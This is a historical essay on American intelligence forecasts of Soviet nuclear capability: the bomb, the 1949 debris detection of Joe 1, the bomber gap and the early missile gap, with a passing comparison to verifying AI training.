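They misread a second clue in the same documents. A plutonium reactor can use either heavy water or very pure graphite as its moderator. Arneson reported definite proof of a large Soviet heavy-water program and "not even low grade rumors" of suitable graphite. If the Soviets were using only heavy water, he wrote, they could not have a bomb before mid-1951. He did not rule out graphite, and the earliest date for a bomb, mid-1950, allowed for it. But the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* recounts that the Soviets had chosen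 graphite because it was quicker. A graphite reactor made the plutonium for their first bomb.

Graphite reactors need purer uranium than heavy-water reactors, so the strict purity limits at Bitterfeld suggested graphite. Lowenhaupt thinks the analysts missed this because the United States had learned to make very pure uranium and used it in both kinds of reactor, and they thought the Soviets might do the same. As in Germany, the Allies could see the heavy water, and it distracted them from what mattered more.

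### What the Soviets learned from spies

The analysts also did not know how much the Soviets had learned from the Manhattan Project. Two physicists on the project, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, gave the Soviets the design of the American plutonium bomb, which they copied for their first test, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*. Having a second source reassured the Soviets that the design was not an American deception. In all, spies passed them about 10,000 pages of technical material. Soviet engineers also used the Smyth Report, an official history that the American government published in August 1945, as a guide to the problems they would have to solve.

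The stolen design also made good uranium ore less important. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but separating enough uranium-235 from poor ore would have been slow and expensive for the Soviets. They could make plutonium from the ore they had, but a plutonium bomb needs a more difficult design called implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core from all sides. The spies supplied that design, so the Western effort to corner the uranium market delayed the Soviets less than its planners had hoped.

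Burr, citing the historian David Holloway, estimates that spying saved the Soviets a year or two. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* likewise concludes that they could have built a bomb within a few years without spying. By Burr's estimate, an unaided program would have produced a bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. That range includes the British forecast but ends almost two years before the date the Americans thought most probable, so ignorance of the spying can explain at most about half of the error in that date.

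The CIA was slow to revise its view even after the test. Steury notes that in July 1950, months after the British arrested Fuchs, the agency still held that the Soviets had gained nothing from penetrating the Manhattan Project.

German scientists probably contributed less to the Soviet bomb than the spies did. Steury thinks their presence should have warned the analysts, because he believes Heisenberg's team was close to a bomb at the end of the war. The Alsos findings contradict that belief about Heisenberg's team. Riehl's team could offer experience in making uranium metal, which was useful but far from all that a weapon required.

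### Why the forecast failed

The analysts' confidence in geology is the best-documented cause of the forecasting error. A month after the test, Willard Machle, who ran the CIA's new Office of Scientific Intelligence, complained to Hillenkoetter of the "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating Soviet uranium, which had relied entirely on geological reasoning from old data. Machle had an interest in blaming older methods, but the June 1947 report supports his criticism.

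Steury suggests that the analysts, many of whom were scientists, may also have been unused to "softer" information from secret sources. Lowenhaupt's memoir makes this hard to believe. His colleagues interviewed the Bitterfeld engineers repeatedly, had the samples tested and took the agent's figures seriously. In 1948 they even joined a British plan to poison the calcium with a form of boron that absorbs neutrons especially well, and dropped it only after distillation stopped for a year and the British agent lost his nerve. They clearly believed the calcium was going into a plutonium program, but they could not accept what that implied about the ore.

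Senior analysts at ORE paid too little attention to the Soviet bomb. ORE wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none devoted to the subject. The analysts were busy with Berlin, Italy and the question of whether Stalin intended to start a war, which they correctly judged unlikely. On 20 September 1949, after American aircraft had collected debris from the first Soviet test, ORE issued a paper that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. But the atomic specialists had reported regularly throughout and given the same dates, so more attention from ORE would have helped only if it had led someone to question the uranium figures.

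Historians have argued most about how atomic intelligence was organized. Houghton contends that the United States succeeded against Germany because Groves controlled every stage of atomic intelligence, and failed against the Soviet Union because it dismantled his system after the war. Collection became piecemeal, and analysts in different agencies filled the gaps with speculation. He also argues that forecasts that a Soviet bomb was years away made better intelligence seem less urgent, and that the resulting poor intelligence kept the forecasts unchanged.

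In a review of Houghton's later book (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues, *Book Review Roundtable*), Joshua Rovner and Timothy McDonnell question the argument for central control. Rovner says it helps only if someone in the government has a better estimate that is not reaching the top. Houghton's own evidence suggests that nobody did, so a stronger chief might only have given the wrong answer more authority. McDonnell attributes the difference between the German and Soviet cases to access, because Alsos could question German physicists and search their laboratories, while nobody could do that in the Soviet Union.

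The Bitterfeld case supports Rovner, because one small group had both the calcium and the ore figures. The group, which had moved as a unit from the Manhattan Project to the CIA's predecessor, put them in one report and drew the wrong conclusion. Houghton has a better case on counterespionage. According to the CIA's *Venona Part I Documents Illustrating US Response to Soviet Espionage*, an official complained in February 1950 that the joint atomic intelligence committee had not received useful information from counterespionage investigators. But the FBI note on Fuchs in the same collection dates from September 1949, too late to help the forecast.

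Nancy Gallagher goes further than Rovner and blames Groves. Several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. She argues that Groves and others who wanted to keep the American monopoly shut such people out of government for favoring international control of atomic energy, and then maintained a false consensus that the Soviets were far behind. If she is right, putting Groves in charge again would have made matters worse. Rovner agrees that excluding outside scientists did more harm than scattered organization did.

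Their point about exclusion is stronger than the claim that Groves and his allies manufactured the consensus. Lowenhaupt describes a technical misjudgment and mentions no pressure to reach it, and the British made a similar mistake, though they relied partly on the same ore figures. Outside physicists had no better information about Soviet mines, but they knew how little uranium a first bomb required and could have asked why an ore shortage should delay it until 1953.

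## Detecting the Soviet test from the air, September 1949

The American government learned of the first Soviet bomb test from radioactive dust. Analysts still expected the first test to come in 1953, but Air Force weather planes were collecting particles over the northern Pacific, and laboratories were ready to analyze them.

### A detection system with nothing expected to detect

In April 1947 Lewis Strauss had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian successor to the Manhattan Project. He asked who was watching for Soviet atomic tests and found that nobody was. Friedman, Lockhart and Blifford, three Navy scientists who worked on the problem, recall in *Detecting the Soviet Bomb* (1996) that Groves and Oppenheimer thought the Soviets were still a decade from success.

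Intelligence officials had discussed the gap the year before without closing it. Hillenkoetter, who was by then in charge, estimated in June 1947 that a working system would take two years to build. With that lead time, anyone who waited for a forecast of an imminent test before starting would probably miss it. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, Strauss made a more political argument to James Forrestal, the Secretary of the Navy. If the armed services refused the job, he said, the Commission would have to ask Congress for planes and pilots, and Congress would discover that no one had been monitoring.

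On 16 September 1947 General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces responsible for detecting atomic explosions anywhere in the world. The Air Force became a separate service two days later, and in December it set up an office for the task under the deliberately bland name AFOAT-1. Doyle Northrup, who was AFOAT-1's technical director, and Donald Rock point out in *The Detection of Joe 1* (1966) that Eisenhower's order came with no money and no priority. Americans called the Soviet test "Joe 1" after Joseph Stalin.

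Many experts doubted that a distant nuclear test could be detected. Ground tremors, sound, or radioactive debris in the air might give evidence of an explosion, but Oppenheimer thought an explosion high above the ground would leave particles too few and too small to collect. In March 1948, Frederick Henriques, the chief scientist of a young Boston company called Tracerlab, calculated that the vaporized material would condense into larger particles as it cooled. That spring, the U.S. Air Force tried all the available methods at the American tests at Eniwetok, in the Pacific, a trial described in its *Report of Operation Fitzwilliam*. The seismic and acoustic results were disappointing, but Henriques was right about the debris, and filters collected usable samples thousands of miles away.

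AFOAT-1 wanted $30 million for its initial research program, but the Pentagon's Research and Development Board cut this to $12 million and then to $6 million. Even so, it had a network in routine operation by the spring of 1949. Weather planes flew long patrols from Alaska. Every three hours the crews, who had not been told what the filter paper was for, depressurized the aircraft to put a fresh sheet in the sampler.

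### Alert 112

The Soviet Union exploded its bomb at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 29 August 1949, and the wind carried the debris east. On 3 September a WB-29, a bomber converted for weather reconnaissance, flew from Japan to Alaska at 18,000 feet. Technicians checked one of its filter papers and counted 85 radioactive decays a minute. The alert threshold was 50, but it had been 100 until 1 August, so this paper would not have triggered an alert under the old rule. A second paper from the same flight gave 153.

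This was the network's 112th alert. The staff had traced the previous 111 to causes such as volcanoes and ordinary variation in background radiation. AFOAT-1 had chosen to accept many false alarms to avoid missing a faint signal, and this was practical because chemists could check each alert afterward.

The staff had reason to expect another false alarm. Northrup and Rock recall that a chart left over from Friday's intelligence briefing gave 1951 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet test. But the staff's procedure was to treat every alert as a possible test, so they spent the Labor Day weekend sending up more planes. They also plotted how quickly the first sample's radioactivity was falling, and the decay looked more and more like that of fresh fission products.

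Their superiors were more cautious. On 9 September Hillenkoetter sent Truman a memorandum that listed an atomic explosion in Asia as one of four possible causes. The others were a volcano, gas from the American plutonium works at Hanford, and waste or an accident at a Soviet atomic plant. He noted that there had been volcanic activity north of Japan on 2 September.

The follow-up flights made it very unlikely that the radioactivity came from a volcano. Between 3 and 16 September, 92 special flights collected more than 500 radioactive samples from places as far apart as Guam, the North Pole and the British Isles. Of these, 167 gave more than 1,000 counts a minute.

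The Navy also found evidence in rainwater. Its scientists had noticed that a radiation counter on their laboratory roof registered more activity in wet weather, because rain washes particles out of the air. They put up aluminum roofs of a thousand square feet in Washington and on Kodiak Island, Alaska, and collected the runoff. Adding aluminum sulphate made the fine particles clump and sink, which greatly concentrated the radioactive material. Samples from the September rain at Kodiak measured tens of thousands of counts a minute.

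When the cloud headed out over the Atlantic, the Air Force wanted the British to sample it too. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the Atomic Energy Commission's official history, the Commission's general manager feared that a warning might violate the law on sharing atomic information, but he telephoned the British representative anyway. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September, so without his call Britain might have missed important evidence.

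Meanwhile, meteorologists at the US Weather Bureau used weather records and the place, height and time of each sample to work out where the air had been on earlier days. They concluded that the debris came from an explosion between 27 and 29 August.

Tracerlab did most of the chemistry at its laboratory in Berkeley, California, and AFOAT-1 sent a separate sample to Los Alamos as a check. The two laboratories were not fully independent, since the head of the Los Alamos group had helped Tracerlab improve its methods. The Navy's rainwater samples and the samples from British flights were better checks because different people had collected them with different equipment.

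On 19 September, a panel led by Vannevar Bush that included Oppenheimer questioned the scientists in Washington. Samples from across the northern hemisphere matched in composition and age, and the debris was too widespread to have come from anything but one large fission reaction. The panel unanimously agreed that the evidence was consistent with an atomic bomb.

AFOAT-1 had nearly lost its funding during this work. On 12 September a study panel that knew nothing of the alert recommended cutting its budget to $1.7 million less than AFOAT-1 had already committed. By 16 September the Research and Development Board had approved the cut and ordered the spending to stop. The board's chairman had to be persuaded to reverse the order.

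### How debris dates an explosion

When uranium or plutonium nuclei split, they produce many different radioactive substances in proportions that laboratories can measure in advance. Take two of these fission products. Let R0 be the number of atoms of the first divided by the number of atoms of the second at the moment of the explosion, and let R be the same ratio in the sample. Each substance decays at a constant rate λ, which equals ln 2 divided by its half-life, so after a time t the ratio is R = R0 × e^(−(λ1 − λ2)t). Solving for the time gives

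t = ln(R0/R) / (λ1 − λ2)

The great advantage of using a ratio is that the chemists don't need to know what share of the debris the filter caught.

This example uses real half-lives but invented ratios. Molybdenum-99 has a half-life of 2.75 days, so λ1 is 0.252 per day. Zirconium-95 has a half-life of 64 days, so λ2 is 0.011 per day. Suppose the explosion makes equal numbers of the two kinds of atom (R0 = 1), and a chemist later finds 9 atoms of molybdenum-99 for every 100 of zirconium-95 (R = 0.09). Then t = 2.41/0.241, or 10 days. If the chemist measured the sample on 8 September, the explosion took place on 29 August.

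A 10 percent error in the measured ratio would move this date by only about ten hours. With two slower-decaying substances, cerium-141 (half-life 32.5 days) and cerium-144 (285 days), the same error would move it by about five days. Fast-decaying products therefore give the most precise dates, but only about one two-thousandth of the molybdenum-99 is left after a month, which is one reason the Air Force needed to collect debris quickly.

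Tracerlab calculated such "radioactive birthdays" for several substances. In a bomb, all the fission products form in an instant, so every calculation should give the same date. A reactor makes them over weeks or months. The long-lived ones build up while the short-lived ones decay, so different pairs of fission products would give different dates. Agreement among the dates was evidence of a bomb rather than an accident at a Soviet reactor.

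According to Invention & Technology, Tracerlab put the explosion at midnight Greenwich time on 29 August, only an hour off. General Vandenberg, by then the Air Force Chief of Staff, told the Secretary of Defense only that it had happened between 26 and 29 August.

The debris also showed what kind of bomb the Soviets had exploded. The samples contained neptunium-239, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, and the amount indicated that the bomb held a good deal of ordinary uranium. From this and the other results, AFOAT-1 concluded that it was a plutonium bomb with a uranium tamper, a heavy shell that holds the core together slightly longer so that more of it can split. Navy chemists later separated plutonium from the Kodiak rain, and its mix of isotopes pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

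Invention & Technology holds that the similarity to the Nagasaki bomb showed that the Soviets had spied on a massive scale, but the dust doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Any competent team might surround plutonium with uranium, and in 1950, well after it had these results, the CIA still saw no benefit to the Soviets from spying.

The debris was also a poor guide to the explosion's location. Analysts could tell from the winds only that it had happened over Asia, somewhere between the 35th and 170th meridians east, a band that stretches more than a third of the way around the globe. They found the site later, when they re-examined the acoustic records and noticed weak signals at two stations.

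### The announcement and the American response

Truman hesitated to announce the news because Britain had just devalued the pound and he was not certain that the Soviets had a bomb. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had also sided with the few experts who doubted the evidence. But about three hundred people knew, and a leak seemed inevitable. Truman announced on 23 September that "within recent weeks an atomic explosion occurred in the U.S.S.R." In the statement, published by the Truman Library, he did not call it a bomb or explain how he knew.

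Burr writes that the announcement probably stunned Soviet leaders because they did not know that the United States could detect a test. They had wanted secrecy to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own program. They soon learned the detection method from spies at the British Embassy.

The Americans did speed up, though they had already been planning part of the increase. Officials had drafted a proposal to produce more bomb material before they knew of the test, and the news gave them a powerful new argument for it. Senator Brien McMahon, chairman of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wanted much more because he believed the country could never have enough atomic bombs.

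The test had a larger effect on the debate over the hydrogen bomb. In this weapon an atomic explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen, and its power has no theoretical limit. At the end of October the Commission's scientific advisers, under Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed an all-out effort to build one, though they gave such an effort a better than even chance of success within five years. Most of them called the bomb "a weapon of genocide" and argued that if the Soviets built one, American atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. McMahon and Strauss opposed the advisers' recommendation. McMahon thought war was inevitable and saw the hydrogen bomb as the only sure defense.

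On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to continue. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb* (2009) calls the Soviet test a major impetus. The timing fits, although the Communist victory in China had also raised fears the previous autumn. In April an interagency report, NSC 68, called for a huge increase in military spending. Burr counts the Soviet bomb as one of several stimuli for it.

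### Detection and forecast

On 20 September, the day after the panel met, Bush and his colleagues sent Vandenberg their findings, which confirmed that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. The same day, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued its paper, which still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

Hillenkoetter defended the forecast before McMahon's committee in October, saying, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." Representative Chester Holifield supported him, saying that nobody could order intelligence out of Russia like groceries. Another member asked how the Soviets had hit on the best method without help, and Hillenkoetter credited the quality of Soviet science.

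The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Security and Intelligence* (1951) called the forecast a "notable defeat", but gave committee members much of the credit for the detection system. It said that missing the Soviet tests could have been nearly disastrous.

AFOAT-1 could detect a Soviet bomb test after it happened but could not warn that one was coming. It could detect the test because the explosion scattered fission products across borders. Training an AI model does not scatter evidence across borders. In July 1948 a Navy chemist sampled pond water in Alaska and found no fission products, so he could rule out a Soviet explosion in the air during the previous few years. Water sampled in July 1949 would have been just as clean, although the Soviet bomb was almost ready.

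Air sampling could not detect weapons research or a bomb that nobody had exploded. The United States had dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without testing the design first, and another country could have stockpiled such bombs without putting any debris in the air. When Truman made his decision on the hydrogen bomb, the US government did not know that the Soviets had been working on one since 1948, according to Air Force Magazine (2015).

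The debris also could not show how many more bombs the Soviets would build or how they might deliver them. Air Force intelligence tried to estimate both within two weeks of Truman's announcement. It judged that Soviet Tu-4 bombers could already carry atomic bombs to the northwestern United States and return, and could reach targets farther east on one-way flights. But according to Burr, the Soviets still had only a few deliverable bombs at the end of 1951 and did not start large-scale production until 1953.

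## The bomber gap, 1954–58

By 1954 the Soviet Union had atomic bombs but few aircraft that could carry one to the United States and return. The Tu-4, a copy of the wartime American B-29, could reach most American cities only on a one-way flight. On May Day 1954 a new four-engine jet bomber flew over Moscow. The Americans called it the Bison and thought it nearly matched the B-52, their own new heavy bomber. A year later they believed they had seen so many Bisons that the Soviet Union must be overtaking them in heavy bombers. This supposed lead became known as the bomber gap.

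### How ten bombers became forty

In the best-known version of the story, analysts overcounted Soviet bombers at the Aviation Day display of July 1955. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, the same ten Bisons apparently flew around the reviewing stand in different formations, so observers thought there were at least 20. Analysts then allowed for planes under repair. By the usual rules, about half of a fleet would be fit to fly on a given day, so 20 in the air implied as many as 40 in all.

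Each step doubled the number. The analysts would have gone wrong at the second step even if they had counted correctly, because the ten aircraft were probably all the Bisons that existed.

American estimates had begun to rise before July. *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council dated 27 April, reported that observers at parade rehearsals had seen as many as ten Bisons flying in formation. This count was sound because all ten were in view at once. But the Air Force inferred from it that at least 17 existed and that production had started in August 1954. It projected that the Soviets would have built 55 by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957, when output would reach 13 a month. Analysts had previously expected production to start in the third quarter of 1955 and only 50 of the bombers to be in service by mid-1957.

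The July display seemed to confirm the new figures. The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter of Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, writes that American air attachés reported ten Bisons, then nine, then another nine. The Air Force again assumed that about twice as many existed. A CIA (1992) history of the U-2 spy plane gives a higher count, with more than 30 sightings over the spring and summer.

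### A forecast built on American assumptions

In March 1956 an NIE estimated that the Soviets had about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, a second type of heavy bomber, and a review 14 months later gave similar numbers. The forecasts of how many bombers they would have were much worse than these estimates of how many they already had. The table draws on the CIA's history of the estimates, the April briefing, and *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, in which the president's son, a White House aide, compared the NIEs of 1957 and 1958.

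| Estimate | Date forecast | Soviet heavy bombers |
|---|---|---|
| NIE, 1954 | Mid-1959 | About 100 jet bombers |
| Air Force calculation, April 1955 | End of 1957 | 247 Bisons built |
| NIE, March 1956 | Mid-1959 | 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service |
| Special NIE, January 1957 | Mid-1960 | 500 Bisons and 300 Bears in service |
| NIE, 1957 | 1960 | 400–600, including tankers |
| NIE, 1958 | 1960 | 100–200, including tankers |
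| Actual force | Whole Cold War | Fewer than 100 Bisons ever built; about 100 Bears in service |

Part of the error came from expecting the Soviets to develop bombers in the same order as the Americans. The United States had gone from the B-29 to the much larger B-36 and then to the B-52. Analysts assumed that the Soviets would go from the Tu-4 to a jet heavy bomber, presumably with something like the B-36 in between, and would reach mass production by the end of the decade. When the Bison appeared in numbers with no such predecessor, they inferred a crash program, and therefore rapid production, without asking whether the Soviets were following a different path.

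The Bear fitted the American pattern even less well. It was a turboprop, with propellers driven by turbine engines. According to the April briefing, American intelligence was "at a loss to explain" why the Soviets would build one when they already had a jet bomber in production. A tanker to refuel the jets seemed a more urgent need. Yet the Bear became the mainstay of the Soviet heavy bomber force, and the Soviets apparently were never satisfied with the Bison.

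Analysts also made assumptions about what Soviet leaders wanted. Kaplan writes that American targeting studies had found that the Soviets would need about 500 intercontinental bombers to destroy their presumed targets, and that analysts gave more weight to evidence that fitted this number. The March 1956 NIE disclaimed confidence in the forecast in its foreword and acknowledged relying partly on judgments of what Soviet leaders would think they needed. It also warned that the Soviets might concentrate on missiles instead, as they later did. But none of these doubts changed the figures of 400 and 300.

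A simple check on production would have raised doubts. The same NIE predicted that the Soviets would build about 700 Bisons by mid-1959, some of which would not go to operational units. To reach that total from about 40 in January 1956, they would have needed to build almost 16 a month.

The Army's intelligence chief made this kind of argument in a footnote to the January 1957 estimate. He wrote that the Soviets would have to add more than ten Bisons a month to have 500 in service by mid-1960, but that they were building only two or three a month and had been for some time. He proposed a range of 180 to 500. Adding three a month to the existing 40 gives about his lower figure, which was still far more than the Soviets ever built. His arithmetic was right, although the Army competed with the Air Force for money and so had its own reason to doubt a bomber threat.

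### Congress and the B-52

The alarm became public almost at once. In May 1955 the magazine *Aviation Week* said every American should be shocked by the growth of Soviet air power, and accused senior civilian officials of hiding what had flown over Moscow (the newspaper report *New Russian Planes* gives the details). In early 1956 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force Chief of Staff, told a Senate committee that the Soviets already had more Bisons than the United States had B-52s. He added that they would keep this lead for some time if production grew as the Air Force predicted.

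Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator and former Secretary of the Air Force, opened hearings on American air power on 16 April 1956. His subcommittee heard 100 witnesses. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Symington Subcommittee's Airpower Findings* (1957) reprints its conclusions that the Soviets had more jet heavy bombers than the United States, were building them faster, and would have the stronger long-range air force by 1958–60 unless American plans changed. Twining had asked for six more wings of bombers, or about 300 B-52s. The subcommittee also found that the United States had several times as many medium jet bombers as the Soviet Union, but this got much less emphasis. Its three Democrats supported the report. Its two Republicans did not, and one of them, Leverett Saltonstall, wrote a minority report, published as *Dissenting View of Symington Airpower Report* (1957).

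In June 1956, before the hearings ended, Senate Democrats proposed adding $1.16 billion to the Air Force budget. Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson called the effort "phony" and said the Bison was vastly inferior to the B-52, according to the press report *Extra Money Held Unnecessary*. Republicans offered $500 million. The Senate voted for almost $1 billion more than the administration had requested.

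Wilson himself had taken the estimates seriously. Shortly before the hearings he had raised the production goal for the B-52 from 17 a month to 20, when Boeing was building about six. The Press (1956) reported that General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the American bomber force, wanted still more. In 1957 Wilson cut the goal to 15, explaining that American intelligence had overrated Soviet production. Time's *Airplane Slowdown* describes the goal of 20 as theoretical, so the bomber gap probably had less effect on the number of B-52s than the size of the political fight suggests.

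### The U-2 over Soviet bomber bases

Eisenhower needed better evidence, and by the summer of 1956 he had an aircraft that could collect it, the CIA's U-2. The unarmed plane could fly 2,950 miles and reach 72,000 feet, higher than Soviet fighters could climb. Eisenhower worried that flying it over the Soviet Union might start a war, so he approved only ten days of flights.

The first U-2 to enter Soviet airspace took off from Wiesbaden in West Germany on 4 July. It photographed the Leningrad shipyards and several large airfields where analysts hoped to count Bisons. The next day another U-2 flew over Moscow and more than 200 kilometers beyond. Clouds hid most of the city, but the plane's A-2 camera, fitted with haze filters, took usable pictures. The targets that day included the Fili factory, which built the Bison, and the airfield at Ramenskoye, where the Soviets tested it. Two flights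 on 9 July covered parts of Ukraine and Belorussia, though a broken shutter ruined much of the film from one of them. A fifth flight, on 10 July, reached Crimea.

The Soviets protested that day, and Eisenhower stopped the flights. The CIA had assured him that Soviet radar probably could not track the U-2, but the film showed fighters trying to climb to it.

By the end of August photo interpreters had studied nine long-range bomber bases and found no Bisons at any of them. This was strong evidence against the Air Force's claim, reported in the CIA history of the U-2, that the Soviets had almost 100, but weaker evidence about the exact number. The March NIE had listed about 25 home bases for long-range bombers, three of them in the Far East, where no U-2 had been. If all the Bisons had been at two of the 25 bases, and the U-2s had photographed nine at random, they would have had a 40 percent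 chance of missing both. The agencies evidently didn't think the photographs showed that there were no Bisons in service, because their estimate for October was still 40.

### Tail numbers at the Fili factory

The other correction came from evidence collected on the ground in Moscow. American attachés could watch the Fili factory from outside. New Bisons took off from its runway for a nearby military airfield and never returned, so each takeoff meant that a new bomber had been delivered. Air Force analysts calculated the factory's floor space from wartime German aerial photographs. They assumed that it ran two shifts, that its workers would get faster with practice, and that the Soviets would soon open a second factory. From this they estimated how many bombers the Soviets could build if they used their factories as the Air Force expected.

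A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor looked for evidence of what the factory was building. They had no formal authority to analyze Soviet weapons, but they were responsible for estimating Soviet military spending and had learned to read factory markings on other goods. The Air Force assumed the factory made Bisons in batches of ten, but in the attachés' photographs the economists found tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, and none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29.

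The missing planes might not have been photographed. A second set of markings showing when each plane was made helped rule this out. About as much time had passed between numbers 22 and 24 as between 24 and 31. If the factory used every number, the first interval covered two planes and the second covered seven. If it numbered planes in batches of five and skipped the next five numbers after each batch, both intervals covered two planes. The timing therefore fitted batches of five, which meant the factory was building about half as many Bisons as the Air Force thought.

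Air Force analysts replied that the sample was too small to overturn an estimate that agreed with the factory's floor space, the 1955 display and their view of Soviet aims. Their objection to the sample was reasonable, but floor space shows only what a factory could make, and their view of Soviet aims was one of the assumptions in dispute.

The photographs had their clearest effect on policy, because they gave the White House grounds to refuse Air Force requests for more B-52s. The production evidence, not the photographs, corrected the forecast. In January 1957, more than four months after the interpreters had finished, the agencies raised their prediction for Bisons from 400 to 500. Secrecy was one reason the photographs did not correct it, since CIA security officers would not allow U-2 material in the agency's publications and many analysts never saw it. Secrecy also prevented officials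 from explaining to Congress why they began giving lower production figures in November 1956, and some members suspected the White House of reducing the figures to save money.

Production evidence did more to lower the forecast. In a memorandum of 16 May, *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (CIA, 1957), the Board of National Estimates judged from observed deliveries that the Soviets probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears in service. The previous summer's National Intelligence Estimate had predicted about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears by mid-1957. The Board now doubted that the Soviets would have 800 heavy bombers by 1960. The credit can't be divided exactly, because the U-2 had also photographed the Fili factory and contributed to the new production figures.

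Kaplan thinks that Sputnik ended the argument in October 1957, because analysts could then say that the Soviets had chosen missiles over bombers. Sputnik probably made it easier for the agencies to lower their forecast, but in their November NIE they still predicted 400 to 600 Soviet heavy bombers and tankers by 1960. They made the large cut in the 1958 NIE, where they concluded that the Soviets had probably decided not to build up their heavy bombers quickly.

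### Was the air display a deception?

The CIA's history of the U-2 states as fact that the same Soviet bombers flew past repeatedly in 1955, while its history of the estimates says only that they apparently did. Kaplan notes that some analysts suggested this years later and that nobody has confirmed it.

The production figures make it likely that ten Bisons flew past repeatedly, rather than 28 different ones. The agencies estimated that the Soviets had built about 40 by July 1956. If output in the previous year was two or three a month, there were only about 5 to 17 at the time of the display.

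It is harder to say whether the Soviets meant to mislead foreign analysts. They might have sent the bombers around again just to impress the crowd. Their conduct the following year doesn't suggest a sustained bluff. When Twining visited Moscow at their invitation in June 1956, they showed his party more than Western airmen had seen before. Shepley, a *Time* correspondent who covered the visit, reported that the main conclusion was that the United States had been overrating Soviet air power.

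In the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies considered whether the Soviets had tricked them into overestimating the existing bomber force. They were certain that at least 22 Bisons and 12 Bears existed, because competent observers had seen that many in the air together on 26 April 1956. They thought deception was unlikely, since the Soviets had passed up easy ways to inflate the numbers and had let through evidence that lowered them.

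The agencies were less sure about the forecast. They considered whether the Soviets might be running a small bomber program to make the United States expect a large one. They thought this unlikely, reasoning that the Soviets needed a powerful intercontinental force and would build bombers because they would have to rely on them for some years. But the forecast rested on the same reasoning, so this was not an independent check. The drafters conceded that they might be deceiving themselves.

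Even if the July display was a deliberate trick, it can't explain the whole error. In April, the Air Force had already predicted 247 Bisons after observers saw ten real ones flying together.

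## The missile gap: how the estimates were made and used, 1957–60

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced that the Soviet Union had successfully tested an ICBM. Less than six weeks later a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. American analysts, who had overestimated the future Soviet bomber force for two years, now began to overestimate the country's missile force. The "missile gap" was the widespread belief that the Soviet Union would soon have many more ICBMs than the United States, perhaps enough to destroy American bombers on the ground. The analysts expected the danger to be greatest in mid-1961, but the Soviets had only four ICBM launchers at that time.

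### What the tests revealed, and what Khrushchev claimed

The Americans learned a good deal about the missile itself, which they called the SS-6. A U-2 photographed the test range at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, from a distance on 5 August 1957, and another flew directly over it two days after the TASS announcement. Radar and intercepted telemetry supplied details of the missile's test flights. By 1959 American experts had correctly put the missile's weight at about 500,000 pounds and its warhead at 6,000, according to an internal history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which appears in Bird and Bird.

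A February 1961 briefing note by Sherman Kent, preserved in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), describes how uneven the evidence was. The analysts were confident that they had detected nearly every successful ICBM launch, and they were fairly sure of the missile's performance. Their evidence on production and deployment was "fragmentary and equivocal". Kent would have preferred to give no numbers, but the analysts gave them because the ICBM was the one threat the United States could not answer.

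Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made claims about things the analysts could not see. In February 1959 he announced that his country had "organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also bragged that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, when his son asked why he exaggerated, he replied that the number of missiles wasn't so important as long as "Americans believed in our power".

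The analysts used these boasts although they could not check them. In June 1959 Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow wrote a CIA paper that accepted as fact that mass production had begun. Proctor's economists had challenged the bomber figures, and Inlow ran a missile branch at the agency. That November, in an NIE, the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles* (1959), the agencies admitted that they did not know whether production had started and had no evidence of operational launch sites. They reasoned that the Soviets had had ample time to begin, as Soviet claims implied, and assumed "for planning purposes" that a few missiles would be ready by 1 January 1960.

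The Soviets deliberately exaggerated their missile strength, though they had passed up easy ways to inflate their bomber numbers. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush 1965) describes an attempt to deceive the West for political gain. But the forecast of 500 Soviet missiles was already more than a year old when Khrushchev claimed mass production, so his claim can't have produced the forecast, though it probably made it harder to give up.

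### How a few test flights became 500 missiles

In January 1957, before the first successful ICBM test, the agencies were almost certain that the Soviets would not have a substantial ICBM force by mid-1960. They were right, but they changed their minds within the year. In December a special NIE, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), suggested that the Soviets might be running a "crash" program. The agencies expected the first ten missiles to be ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. The Soviets could then have 100 about a year later, and 500 two or at most three years after the first ten. Briefing notes on the estimate, the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, put the force of 500 between mid-1960 and mid-1962 and attributed the revision to impressive Soviet testing.

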